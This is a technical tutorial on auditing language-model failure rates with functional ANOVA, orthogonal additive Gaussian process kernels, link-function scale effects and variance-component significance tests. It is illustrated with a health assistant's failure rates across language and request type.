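The usual rule is that every component except the constant must average to zero over each of its attributes. The interaction between language and request type must therefore average to zero over languages for every request type, and over request types for every language. An overall average of zero is not enough. A term that is +2 in both second-language cells and −2 in both native-speaker cells averages to zero overall, but it is just a main effect of language.

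Under this rule, the auditor can calculate the components one after another:

- f₀ is the average of f over the reference distribution.
- f₁(x₁) is the average of f with x₁ held fixed, minus f₀.
- f₁₂(x₁, x₂) is the average of f with x₁ and x₂ held fixed, minus f₀, f₁(x₁) and f₂(x₂).

Interactions among three or more attributes follow the same pattern. The result is the *functional ANOVA* of f, named after the analysis of variance. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) states the theorem that every function has exactly one such decomposition for a given reference distribution. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) expresses the rule differently, requiring every component to have mean zero and every pair of components to be uncorrelated.

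If the attributes are independent in the reference distribution, the variances of the components add up to the variance of f:

Var(f) = Var(f₁) + Var(f₂) + … + Var(f₁₂) + …

The variance of one component is its *Sobol index*, which researchers often report as a share of the total. With equal weight on the four cells, the health assistant has an average failure rate of 7.75% and these components:

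| Component | Size (percentage points) | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | ±1.75 | 3.06 | 11.7% |
| Request type | ±4.75 | 22.56 | 86.2% |
| Interaction | ±0.75 | 0.56 | 2.1% |
| Total | | 26.19 | 100% |

Variance shares are based on squared effects, so they make small effects look even smaller. An interaction with only 2.1% of the variance makes the language gap more than twice as large for medication questions as for symptom questions. An auditor should report the effects in percentage points along with the variance shares.

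Functional ANOVA also assigns as much variation as it can to main effects. Lengerich and colleagues define an interaction as the variation that main effects cannot explain, a reasonable convention that can surprise people. For the model that fails only on prompts that are both long and in Hindi, language, length and their interaction each get a third of the variance, even though neither attribute causes any failures without the other. A main effect is an average difference, so it doesn't show that the attribute matters by itself.

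The components also change with the reference distribution. If 80% of the health assistant's users were native speakers, with half of each group's questions about medication, the average failure rate would be 6.7%. The effect of language would be −0.7 points for native speakers and +2.8 for second-language writers, and the effect of request type would be ±4.3 points instead of ±4.75. The shares of variance would be 9.4% for language, 88.9% for request type and 1.7% for the interaction. Sobol indices can therefore differ between two audits even when the four failure rates are the same. An auditor who compares them has to check that both audits used the same reference distribution.

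### The orthogonal additive kernel

We can build the rule into the GP's prior, so that every function drawn from it obeys the rule. Durrande, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2011) derived the necessary kernel in *ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis*. Lu and colleagues combined it with the interaction variances and the Newton–Girard shortcut of Duvenaud and colleagues, and called the result the *orthogonal additive kernel*.

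The derivation begins with one attribute, whose effect f has a GP prior with kernel k. Let S be the average of f over the reference distribution of that attribute. S is a weighted sum (or integral) of jointly normal values, so it is normal too. Its covariance with f(x) is c(x), the average of k(x, s) over s. Its variance is V, the average of k(s, t) over independent draws s and t. We now condition on S = 0, as if the auditor had observed without error that the effect averages to zero. The standard rule for conditioning normal variables gives another GP with mean zero and the kernel

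k̃(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − c(x)c(x′)/V

We can check this by averaging over x. The first term becomes c(x′), the second becomes V × c(x′)/V, and the difference is zero.

For an attribute with finitely many values, k is a table of covariances and the averages are weighted sums. Suppose the effects for native speakers and second-language writers start out independent, each with variance v. With equal weights, the new table has v/2 on the diagonal and −v/2 off it, so the two effects are always equal in size and opposite in sign. If native speakers make up 80% of the reference distribution, their effect is a quarter the size of the effect for second-language writers and opposite in sign, as with the −0.7 and +2.8 points in the reweighted example.

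For a continuous attribute, the constraint reduces the prior variance where most of the prompts are. Assume that log prompt length has a standard normal distribution, and that k is a squared exponential kernel with variance 1 and length-scale 1. Then

k̃(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) − (√3/2) exp(−(x² + x′²)/4)

The prior variance of the length effect falls from 1 to 0.13 at the average length, but only to 0.88 two standard deviations away. It falls more at the average because a large effect at typical lengths would be hard to balance out at other lengths.

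The kernel for an interaction is the product of the constrained kernels of its attributes. With two languages and two request types, this leaves one free number, which is added in two diagonally opposite cells and subtracted in the other two, like the ±0.75 in the example. In general, the product kernel makes the interaction average to zero over languages for any fixed request type x₂. This average is a normal variable with mean zero, and its variance is k̃₂(x₂, x₂) times the average of k̃₁ over two independent draws of the language. The constraint on k̃₁ makes that second factor zero, so the variance is zero and the interaction's average is always zero.

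Up to this point, the proof uses only the separate distribution of each attribute. Lu and colleagues first use independence between attributes to show that the components match the functional ANOVA. They hold the attributes of one component fixed and average the whole sum over all the others. Every component that involves one of those other attributes must average to zero. They show this by writing the joint distribution of the other attributes as a product of separate distributions, so they can average over one attribute at a time. The formula for adding variances also requires independence, because the language effect is guaranteed to be uncorrelated with the interaction only if every language has the same mix of request types. When attributes are correlated, the kernel still gives unique components, but they no longer represent averages over real prompts, and their variances may not add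 up to the total.

The previous section's formula for estimating one component still applies when the constrained kernels replace the original ones. Durrande and colleagues proved that each estimated component is then exactly the functional ANOVA component of the overall estimate, so the auditor does not have to compute the averages one after another. This is not true of an ordinary ANOVA decomposition kernel, whose components have the right form but need not average to zero.

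The method also extends to outcomes that change over time. *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes* (2025) requires each effect to average to zero at every moment and finds that the same constrained kernels achieve this. An auditor who repeats an audit monthly could use this to track the effect of language.

*On ANOVA decompositions of kernels and Gaussian random field paths* (Ginsbourger, Roustant and colleagues, 2014) proves that centred kernels make the functional ANOVA components independent in the prior. Conditioning on data still makes them dependent, as in the previous section. The paper also proves that if a kernel leaves out a component, the posterior leaves it out too, however much data there is. This is why the main-effects model had so little uncertainty about the untested cell.

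### Eight-way interactions that needed only two attributes

The choice of kernel can change which interactions an auditor concludes are important. In 2011, Duvenaud and colleagues fitted an additive GP to pumadyn, a data set from a simulated robot arm with eight inputs, and it attributed 99.5% of the variance to the interaction among all eight. In 2022, Lu and colleagues fitted the orthogonal additive kernel to the same data. Two main effects explained 49.2% and 16.5% of the variance, and the interaction between those two inputs explained 34.3%. These three components alone predicted as well as the full model.

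The 99.5% is the share of one kernel parameter, σ₈², in the sum of all such parameters, whereas the 2022 figures are Sobol indices. But Lu and colleagues also compared the kernel parameters directly, and theirs gave more weight to lower-order interactions on every data set.

An eight-way interaction can appear even when only two inputs matter. The fitted length-scale for an irrelevant input can become very long, which makes its kernel close to 1 for any two values. Multiplying by six such kernels changes almost nothing, so the eighth-order term behaves like an interaction between the two relevant inputs. The constraint prevents this. When k is 1 everywhere, c and V are also 1, so the constrained kernel is 1 − 1 × 1/1 = 0, and any product that includes it is also 0.

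The results for yes/no outcomes are more relevant to failure rates. Judging by the kernel parameters in the 2011 paper, sixth-order interactions accounted for 96.4% of the variance in a diabetes data set, and third-order interactions accounted for 99.7% in a liver data set. With the orthogonal kernel, main effects accounted for nearly all the variance in every yes/no data set from that paper, and predictive accuracy did not differ significantly. Lu and colleagues also used ten attributes to predict which customers would leave a bank, and about five components were enough to match the best competing methods. One component was an interaction between age and activity. Among inactive customers, older ones were more likely to leave than younger ones, but among active customers they were less likely to leave.

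These results make it plausible that main effects and pairwise interactions will also describe a language model's failures well, but none of the data sets involved a language model. The indices may also understate weak effects, because Lu and colleagues calculated them from the posterior means, which the prior shrinks towards zero. In the previous section's example, a noise variance of 1 halved the estimated effect of language, which would reduce its Sobol index to a quarter of the true value. Interactions usually have smaller prior variances, so they shrink even more. The auditor can instead calculate the indices for each posterior draw to see how uncertain they are. But a variance can't be negative, so even a nonexistent interaction will have a positive index in every draw, and detecting a real one requires a separate test.

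### Centring with matrices

A simpler way to make effects average to zero is to subtract their average. Ishida and Bergsma (2023), in *Efficient and Interpretable Additive Gaussian Process Regression*, do this with the matrix C = I − 11ᵀ/n, where n is the number of observations and 1 is a column of n ones. If K is the matrix of kernel values for one attribute, CKC is the centred version, and each of its rows and columns sums to zero. This averages over the observed data, so an auditor who deliberately oversampled Hindi prompts would centre the effects on the oversampled mix. The auditor can centre them on the operational profile instead by replacing C with I − 1wᵀ, where w holds the profile's weights, and computing (I − 1wᵀ)K(I − w1ᵀ).

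Subtracting the average and conditioning on an average of zero give slightly different kernels. For an attribute with two values, the kernels differ only in scale, but for curves the difference can be larger. Ginsbourger and colleagues work through the example of Brownian motion, a random path that starts at zero. The path still starts at zero if we condition on an average of zero, but subtracting the average moves the whole path up or down, which gives its starting value a variance of ⅓. Ishida and Bergsma want this shift because they see no reason for an effect to be zero at an arbitrary starting point.

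*Hierarchical ANOVA kernels* combine the centred kernels and never include an interaction without its main effects. Since each interaction is a product of main-effect kernels, adding one introduces no new parameters. This makes models easy to compare but ties the strength of an interaction to the strength of its main effects. Lu and colleagues tried a kernel that ties them in the same way on the concrete-strength data and found that main effects accounted for 71% of the variance, pairs 16% and triples 13%. When each order of interaction had its own variance parameter, the shares were 97.1%, 2.6% and 0.3%. An auditor who uses a hierarchical kernel may therefore attribute more variance to interactions than is needed to fit the data.

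Centring also makes large audits much easier to compute. Standard GP software takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. Ishida and Bergsma had over 200,000 hourly measurements of nitrogen dioxide from 59 stations in London, and these form a complete grid of stations, days and hours. On such a grid, all the centred components share the same eigenvectors, which the software can find separately for each attribute. An audit of six attributes with five values each then requires six 5 × 5 matrices instead of one matrix with 15,625 rows. *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist* (2026) covers incomplete grids, which are harder to handle and closer to most audits.

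On a complete grid, if the auditor measures every cell equally precisely and centres with equal weights, the covariance matrices of any two components multiply to zero, so the components remain independent after conditioning on the data. For failure rates, this independence is only approximate, because the precision of a logit depends on the failure rate itself.

Centring also matters for significance tests. *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wiecha, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) separates main effects from interactions in a similar way before testing them, mainly so that the tests of interactions are meaningful.

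### What the software returns

BoTorch, an open-source library from Meta, includes a model called OrthogonalAdditiveGP. By default it has a constant and main effects, and the user can add pairwise interactions. With the option infer_all_components, it returns a separate posterior for every component, or 22 for six attributes when interactions are included. The output does not include the covariances between components, so an auditor can't use it to calculate an interval for a sum of effects.

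The reference distribution in BoTorch's kernel is unlikely to match an operational profile. The kernel requires all inputs to lie between 0 and 1 and centres each effect over a uniform distribution on that interval, approximating the integrals with 32 points. For prompt length, the auditor can replace each length with its percentile rank in actual use, which makes the distribution uniform. Language and request type are harder to accommodate. If the auditor codes two languages as 0 and 1, the software averages over the whole interval between them, where there are no prompts, so the two languages' effects need not average to zero.

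*Orthogonal Additive Kernels*, a worked example for another open-source library, GPJax, instead assumes that each input has a standard normal distribution. The example transforms seven attributes of 392 cars to fit this assumption, models the cars' fuel consumption, and then calculates a Sobol index for each order of interaction. Lu and colleagues used the same kind of transformation. Without it, their models predicted about as accurately but tended to need more components.

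An auditor who can't make the software use the right distribution can apply the functional ANOVA formulas after fitting the model. Lengerich and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that subtracts the weighted average of each row and column of an interaction table, adds those averages to the main effects, and repeats until the table's row and column averages are all zero. With equal weights, one pass is enough. Applying the algorithm to every posterior draw gives unique effects with correct intervals for whatever reference distribution the auditor chooses. The auditor can also convert each draw from logits to failure rates before decomposing it, which gives effects in percentage points. The attributes that appear to interact on this scale may differ from those that appear to interact in logits.

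## The scale on which effects add

An auditor observes failure counts, but the components of an additive GP sum to a transformed failure rate, such as the logit. The choice of transformation affects the conclusions because two attributes can interact on one scale but not on another.

### From failure counts to a normal posterior

If each of the n answers in a cell fails independently with probability p, the number of failures y has a binomial distribution, and the likelihood is proportional to pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ. A *link function* connects p to the sum of the components, f. Under the logit link, p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Under the probit link, p is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than f. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) explains that the two links behave alike near 50% but approach 0 and 1 at different speeds. If one effect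 lowers the failure rate from 10% to 1%, a second effect of the same size would lower it to 0.09% under the logit link and 0.04% under the probit link, so an auditor of rare failures should try both.

For one cell with a normal prior of mean μ and variance s², the logarithm of the posterior under the logit link is

yf − n log(1 + exp(f)) − (f − μ)²/(2s²) + constant

The logarithm of a normal density is quadratic, but the second term here is not, so the posterior is not normal and has no closed formula. It has a single peak, so a normal distribution can still approximate it. There are three common ways to choose that normal distribution.

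The *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Each cell then has a noise variance of 1/(np(1 − p)), as in the section on additive kernels. Here p comes from the peak of the posterior instead of the observed rate, so a cell without failures has a finite variance.

*Expectation propagation* (EP) approximates each cell's likelihood with a normal-shaped function and improves these approximations one at a time. It replaces one approximation with the exact likelihood, computes the mean and variance of the result, and then adjusts the approximation so that using it gives the same mean and variance. It cycles through the cells until the approximations stop changing.

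*Variational inference* searches for the normal distribution with the smallest mismatch to the posterior. The mismatch measure heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so the fitted distribution tends to be too narrow.

Suppose the health assistant's failure rate on one kind of question is 2% for native speakers, and 300 answers to second-language writers contain no failures. The effect of second-language writing, in logits, has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. We can calculate the exact posterior numerically and compare:

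| Method | Mean effect (logits) | Standard deviation | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −2.73 | 1.15 | 0.23% |
| Laplace | −2.34 | 1.09 | 0.35% |
| Expectation propagation | −2.73 | 1.15 | 0.26% |
| Variational inference | −2.73 | 1.04 | 0.23% |

EP gets the mean and standard deviation exactly right only because there is a single cell. Nickisch and Rasmussen found a similar pattern on real data when they compared the methods with Markov chain Monte Carlo, an accurate sampling method. Laplace made the effects too small, variational inference was slightly overconfident, and EP agreed with the sampler almost perfectly. In their software, EP took about 10 times as long as Laplace, variational inference 150 times and sampling more than 500 times. All three approximations made similar numbers of classification errors, because they usually put each case on the correct side of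 50%, but an auditor needs the rate itself.

The approximation also affects the estimated variances and length-scales of the kernel. Li, John and Solin (2023), in *Improving Hyperparameter Learning under Approximate Inference in Gaussian Process Models*, advise against estimating these parameters with variational inference, a common practice that biases them. They keep variational inference for the posterior but use an EP-like formula for the kernel's parameters, which requires no extra computation. An audit with a few hundred cells is small enough to check its estimates against a sampler's.

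Each method in effect replaces the counts with artificial normal observations, one per cell, each with its own noise variance. The earlier formula for estimating a single component still works, with these variances in place of s². *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (2024) describes a method that needs less computation because it constructs the artificial observations only once, by approximating a Beta distribution on the logit scale. With no failures in 300 answers, matching the mean and variance gives a logit of −7.7 with a standard deviation of 2.2 if the Beta prior is Beta(½, ½), but −6.3 and 1.3 if it is uniform. The shortcut is risky for cells without failures, because the result depends on the Beta prior as well as the GP's own prior.

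### Several answers to the same prompt

Language models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so an auditor can also estimate a failure probability for each prompt. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of a 2025 workshop paper led by Rachel Longjohn, gives each prompt's probability a Beta(α, β) prior. After r failures in n answers, the posterior is exactly Beta(α + r, β + n − r). For tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the paper uses Beta(½, ½), which favours probabilities near 0 and 1. With that prior, 3 failures in 50 answers give a Beta(3.5, 47.5) posterior, whose mean is 6.9%.

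The repeated answers revealed problems that a single run missed. One web-search agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in a single run. After many runs, the most likely number it would answer correctly more than 90% of the time was only 6. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, refused most of 100 harmful requests almost every time, but there was a 90% probability that it would refuse at least one of them less than 2% of the time. Kher and colleagues also saved money by always choosing the prompt whose next answer should reduce uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43–44% fewer answers on average than cycling through the prompts.

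Their model treats prompts as independent, so a failure on one prompt doesn't change the estimate for a similar one. They mention a GP across prompts as an extension but avoid it because of its complexity. An auditor could combine the two approaches by adding a random effect for each prompt to the additive GP. Answers to 300 different prompts usually carry more information about a cell than 300 answers to 30 prompts, and the random effect would also account for this.

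Including a prompt effect in the model also protects against finding a false interaction. Hoetker warns that logit coefficients depend on how much unexplained variation a group contains, so comparing them between groups can mislead. Suppose a distracting sentence raises the logit of failure by 1 for every prompt. In Spanish, every prompt fails 50% of the time without the sentence and 73% with it. In Hindi, half the prompts fail 12% of the time without the sentence and half fail 88%. The Hindi average is also 50%, but the sentence raises it only to 61%. The logit of the average rate therefore rises by 1 in Spanish and 0.45 in Hindi, even though the sentence has the same effect on every prompt's logit.

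### One result on four scales

If effects add, the health assistant's first three failure rates (2%, 4% and 10%) determine the fourth, for medication questions from second-language writers. The prediction depends on the scale:

| Scale on which effects add | Predicted fourth rate | Interaction if the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12.0% | +3 points |
| Probits | 16.4% | −0.06 |
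| Logits | 18.5% | −0.25 |
| Logarithms (rates multiply) | 20.0% | −0.29 |

The same four failure rates give a positive interaction in percentage points and a negative one on the other three scales. If we raise every failure rate to the power of 0.37 before adding, the interaction disappears, because the prediction is then 15.0%, which equals the true rate. If the true rate had been below 12% or above 20%, the interaction would have had the same sign on all four scales.

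Ai and Norton (2003) warned economists about this reversal in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*. The interaction coefficient in a logit model measures a departure from addition in logits, and the interaction in probabilities can have the opposite sign. Norton, Wang and Ai (2004) show in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that, for two attributes with two values each, the interaction in probabilities is a double difference. In this example it is 15 − 10 − 4 + 2 = 3 points. If the interaction coefficient were zero, the fourth rate would be 18.5% and the double difference would be 6.5 points. The logit curve alone therefore produces an interaction of 6.5 points, and the negative coefficient reduces it by 3.5 points.

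The curve does this because a small change in the logit changes the failure rate p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.02 at a failure rate of 2% and 0.09 at 10%, so the same step in logits adds more percentage points at the higher rate. Above 50% the factor shrinks, so an interaction with a positive coefficient in logits can be negative in probabilities. For example, if three cells have rates of 50%, 80% and 80%, an interaction coefficient of +0.5 puts the fourth at 96%, and the double difference is 96 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −14 points.

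Norton and colleagues report that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles published from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and that none of them interpreted the interaction coefficient correctly.

### Interactions that survive every change of scale

Psychologists had met the same problem in memory research. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) gives an example in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in another. Whether this means that forgetting is faster in that condition depends on how the quality of a memory translates into the probability of recall. Of the four plausible curves that Loftus drew, two preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, as the logit and probit curves are, doesn't help, because an S-shaped curve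 bends upward in one part and downward in another.

Only *crossover* interactions remain under every increasing change of scale. In a crossover, the order of one attribute's values by failure rate depends on the other attribute. Suppose the health assistant's failure rate on medication questions were 8% for second-language writers instead of 15%. Second-language writers would then fare worse than native speakers on symptom questions (4% against 2%) but better on medication questions (8% against 10%). No increasing transformation can make those two differences equal, because they have opposite signs. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) call crossover interactions "nonremovable" and all others "removable".

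A crossover makes the interaction unambiguous but can make a main effect ambiguous. In the modified example, second-language writing has an average effect of zero in percentage points, since +2 and −2 cancel. In logits the differences are +0.71 and −0.25, which average to +0.23, so second-language writing appears to increase failures. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) argues that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two table is always ambiguous in this way.

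Each effect compares the sum of two cells with the sum of the other two. When the highest and lowest rates are on the same side of the comparison, the sign of the effect depends on the scale, because stretching the top of the scale increases that side's sum relative to the other and stretching the bottom decreases it. This applies to the interaction with the original rates, where 15% and 2% are on the same side, and to the main effect of language with the modified rates, where 10% and 2% are on the same side.

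Larger tables can contain nonremovable interactions even without a crossover. Loftus gives an example with three values of each factor, which we can read as failure rates:

| | Request type A | Request type B | Request type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Language 2 | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Language 3 | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The languages have the same order for every request type, and the request types have the same order in every language. Suppose that on some increasing scale, each failure rate were the sum of a language score and a request-type score. Language 3 with type B has a higher rate (70%) than language 2 with type C (65%), so its scores must have a higher sum. Likewise, language 2 with type A (45%) must have a higher sum than language 1 with type B (35%). If we add these two inequalities and cancel the shared scores, language 3 with type A must have a higher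 sum, and so a higher rate, than language 1 with type C. But the first rate is 50% and the second is 55%, so no such scale exists.

This test is called *double cancellation*. An auditor could apply it to each of the 100 three-by-three tables contained in a table of five languages and five request types. With so many comparisons, some violations will occur by chance. Loftus likewise cautions that sample averages may show a crossover when the true averages don't, or the reverse.

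### Which scale should an auditor use?

Percentage points are the natural scale for counting people who receive unacceptable answers. Among 10,000 questions of each type, second-language writing adds 200 failures for symptom questions and 500 for medication questions. But it multiplies the odds of failure by 2.04 for symptom questions and by only 1.59 for medication questions. An auditor who ranked problems by odds ratio would start with symptom questions, where removing the language gap would prevent fewer than half as many failures as it would for medication questions.

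Loftus's warning is less of a problem here than in psychology. Loftus argued that the probability of a correct response matters only for what it reveals about some underlying component, such as the strength of a memory. An auditor usually cares about the failure rate itself, so an interaction in percentage points is still a real difference in the number of people affected, even if a change of scale would remove it. But such an interaction can't show that the two attributes combine in some special way inside the model.

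But adding in percentage points can produce impossible predictions. Suppose the auditor had measured every cell except symptom questions from native speakers. The predicted failure rate for that cell would be 4% + 10% − 15% = −1%. Adding in logits gives 2.6%, close to the true 2%, and can never give a rate below 0% or above 100%. A link function also lets the model account correctly for the difference in precision between small and large failure rates.

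Duvenaud and colleagues found that main effects alone were often sufficient on their yes/no data sets, but they didn't fit a model that adds in percentage points, so their experiment can't show which scale needs fewer interactions. Which scale needs fewer may also depend on how failures arise. If second-language writing and medication each independently triggered a separate fault, the rates of acceptable answers would multiply. The fourth failure rate would then be 1 − 0.96 × 0.90/0.98, or 11.8%, close to the 12% that adding percentage points gives.

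For most audits, the best compromise is to fit the model in logits and report effects in percentage points. If the conclusions depend on an interaction, the auditor should state its size on both scales and whether it is a crossover. The definition of the outcome can also create interactions, for example when answers are rounded to a few categories.

### Convert to failure rates before averaging

The link function is nonlinear, so the failure rate at an average logit differs from the average failure rate. The health assistant's four cells have a mean logit of −2.75, which corresponds to a failure rate of 6.0%, but their actual average failure rate is 7.75%. When failures are less common than acceptable answers, an auditor who averages the logits and then converts the result to a rate will generally underestimate the average failure rate.

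Averaging over uncertainty has the same effect. In the earlier example of the untested fourth cell, an interaction prior with t = 0.5 gave a predicted logit of −1.48 with a standard deviation of 1. Converting the mean logit to a probability gives 18.5%, which is the median failure rate. The mean failure rate, averaged over the distribution of the logit, is 22.4%. For 1,000 such questions, the auditor should expect 224 failures instead of 185.

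The auditor should therefore convert every cell's logit to a failure rate in each posterior draw before weighting the rates by the operational profile and averaging over the draws.

### No failures in 300 answers

A cell with no observed failures still has an uncertain failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Kher and colleagues' Beta(½, ½) prior gives a posterior mean of 0.17% and a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.64%. With a uniform prior, the figures are 0.33% and 0.99%.

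The data constrain the logit much less than the failure rate. If the true failure rate were 0.01%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 answers would be 97%. If it were 0.001%, the chance would be 99.7%. These rates differ by 2.3 logits, but seeing no failures is hardly evidence for one over the other. Nickisch and Rasmussen note that when a likelihood is completely flat, the posterior equals the prior. Here the likelihood is nearly flat across all very low failure rates.

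We can see the consequences by changing the prior in the earlier example, where native speakers have a failure rate of 2% and second-language writers have no failures in 300 answers:

| Prior standard deviation of the effect | Mean effect (logits) | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.0% |
| 1 | −1.6 | 0.5% |
| 2 | −2.7 | 0.2% |
| 5 | −5.4 | 0.07% |

The estimated effect grows about sevenfold in logits as the prior widens, though the data stay the same. In percentage points it only doubles, from about −1.0 to −1.9, because the failure rate can't fall below zero. The prior matters even more for Sobol indices, which depend on squared effects. In logits, the squared effect is about 50 times as large in the last row as in the first, so cells with no failures could dominate the variance.

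In a full audit, the auditor can estimate the prior standard deviation from other cells. If the effects of twenty other languages typically differ by half a logit, the first row of the table is the most plausible. With only two or three languages, the auditor has little data for this estimate and should show how the results change with the prior. Collecting more answers also helps, but slowly. Lowering the 95% limit from 1% to 0.1% requires about 3,000 answers with no failures.

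## Testing whether an effect or interaction is real

An additive GP estimates every component included in it, even those whose true effect is zero. Before reporting that a language model's failure rate is different on Hindi prompts, an auditor needs to calculate separately how large the effect is, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the data rule out an effect of zero.

### Size, uncertainty and evidence against zero

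A Sobol index measures only the size of an effect or interaction. Suppose an auditor collects 200 answers for every combination of five languages and five request types, and neither attribute has any effect. The observed failure rates will still differ by chance. If the auditor computes shares of variance directly from these rates, language and request type will each account for a sixth of the variance on average, and their interaction will account for two thirds because it has 16 of the table's 24 degrees of freedom. Collecting more answers would shrink the chance differences but leave the average shares unchanged.

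Putting an interval around the index doesn't solve the problem. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, analyse a common estimation method that sorts samples into bins. In large samples, the estimate is roughly normal if the true index is above zero, but skewed and shifted upwards if the true index is zero, so the usual interval is wrong in the case the auditor needs to test. In one of their examples, 990 of 1,000 inputs had true indices of about 0.0001, yet the estimated indices added up to far more than 1, the theoretical maximum.

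Intervals around an effect show its uncertainty at each value, but they can mislead about whether the effect as a whole is real. Suppose independent estimates for ten age groups are each 1.5 standard errors from zero. Every 95% interval includes zero, but the squared distances sum to 22.5, which noise alone would exceed only about 1% of the time. Cho and Liu (2026), in *Effect-Wise Inference for Smoothing Spline ANOVA on Tensor-Product Sobolev Space*, therefore derive both an interval for each point of an effect and a separate test of whether the whole effect is zero. In their theory, the best test uses less smoothing than the best estimate does.

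A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the effect is zero. The test's *Type I error rate* is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis (a false alarm), and its *power* is how often it detects an effect that exists.

### A test for the pairwise additive model

Wiecha and colleagues developed such a test for additive GPs with main effects and pairwise interactions. To test whether an attribute x₁ matters at all, they gather its main effect and all its interactions, add up their kernels, and multiply the sum by a single parameter δ. The remaining terms share another parameter, λ. The covariance matrix of the observations is then

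δK₁ + λK₂ + s²I

where K₁ contains every term that involves x₁, K₂ contains the rest, and s² is the noise variance. If δ is zero, x₁ has no effect, either alone or in combination. This is a *variance-component test*, because it asks whether one variance is zero. To test a single interaction, they let δ multiply only the kernel for that pair, which they centre first so that it contains no main effects.

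The next step is to fit the model with δ = 0. A model without x₁ can't show how quickly the effect of x₁ changes, so Wiecha and colleagues estimate one length-scale beforehand from the full model and keep it fixed. They then compute the *score statistic*

T = rᵀV⁻¹K₁V⁻¹r

where r is the observations minus their estimated mean and V is the covariance matrix under the null hypothesis. Apart from a constant factor, V⁻¹r is the list of residuals that the null model leaves unexplained. T therefore multiplies the residuals of every two observations by their similarity under K₁ and adds up the products. It is large when similar observations have errors in the same direction.

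For an unordered attribute such as language, with a kernel of 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones, the main-effect part of T is the sum over languages of the squared total residual in each language. If a model without language predicts too few failures in Hindi and too many in English, both totals will be far from zero. If language doesn't matter, the residuals within each language will largely cancel.

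Finally, the researchers approximate the distribution of T under the null hypothesis with a scaled chi-squared distribution that has the same mean and variance. Only large values of T count as evidence of an effect. In the table of five languages and five request types, the interaction test is close to a standard chi-squared test if the 25 observed logits have the same known noise variance. The auditor fits the main effects, sums the squares of the 25 residuals and divides by the noise variance. Without an interaction, the result averages 16 and exceeds 26.3 only 5% of the time.

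A likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the effect, is less convenient here. A variance can't be negative, so δ = 0 is at the edge of the possible range, where the standard theory for that test fails. Huang and Zhang (2008), in *Testing polynomial covariate effects in linear and generalized linear mixed models*, compared likelihood ratio tests with the score test on simulated curves. The likelihood ratio tests needed simulations to find their null distribution and took 50 times as long as the score test, which was also slightly more powerful.

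### Why fewer interactions can mean more power

Wiecha and colleagues also prove a theorem about how quickly an additive GP's posterior concentrates around the true function as data accumulate. The speed depends on the number of attributes in the largest component, not on the total number. In a model with only main effects and pairwise interactions, the largest component always has two attributes.

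Suppose there are six continuous attributes, and the true function is fairly smooth (a smoothness of 2, in the theorem's terms, for both the function and the prior) and has no interactions among three or more attributes. Halving the error then takes about 8 times as much data under a pairwise model, and about 32 times as much under a standard GP, which allows interactions among all six. With ten attributes, the pairwise model still needs about 8 times as much data, but the standard GP needs about 128 times as much.

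The theorem concerns estimation, and Wiecha and colleagues have only a heuristic argument about power. A test that allows for every six-way pattern must distinguish noise from an enormous range of functions, and excluding most of those functions leaves fewer ways for noise to look like an effect. They prove that a pairwise model allows a much smaller set of functions, by a standard measure of size. Their proofs use Matérn kernels, while their software uses squared exponential kernels, which are faster to compute.

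### What the simulations found

Wiecha and colleagues compared their test with others by repeating each simulation 2,000 times. They drew the predictors independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, added normal noise with the same variance as the signal (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1), and set the nominal Type I error rate to 10%. In one scenario, x₁ influenced the outcome only through an interaction with x₂:

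15(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + sin(2πx₃) + sin(2πx₄)

With 100 observations, the tests of whether x₁ matters gave these results:

| Method | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise additive GP | 11.0% | 95.1% |
| Older GP test, standard kernel | 10.4% | 53.1% |
| Older GP test, pairwise kernel | 9.1% | 43.7% |
| Generalized additive model | 13.4% | 20.4% |
| Linear regression | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| Bayesian kernel machine regression, cut-off 0.9 | 2.1% | 92.2% |

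A *generalized additive model* (GAM) is a sum of smooth curves, usually fitted with splines. It did badly here because its test of x₁ covered only the main effect, which was zero. When the researchers added an x₁–x₂ interaction term to the GAM and tested it, power was 100%, but the Type I error rate was 16.6%. The pairwise additive GP had 98.5% power for the same interaction and a Type I error rate of 10.4%. Linear regression with a product term did best, with 100% power and a 10.6% Type I error rate, because the true interaction was exactly a product. The additive GP's advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to know in advance which pair to look at. Cho and Liu also report that the additive GP had more power and better control of Type I error than the GAM tests in mgcv, a widely used R package.

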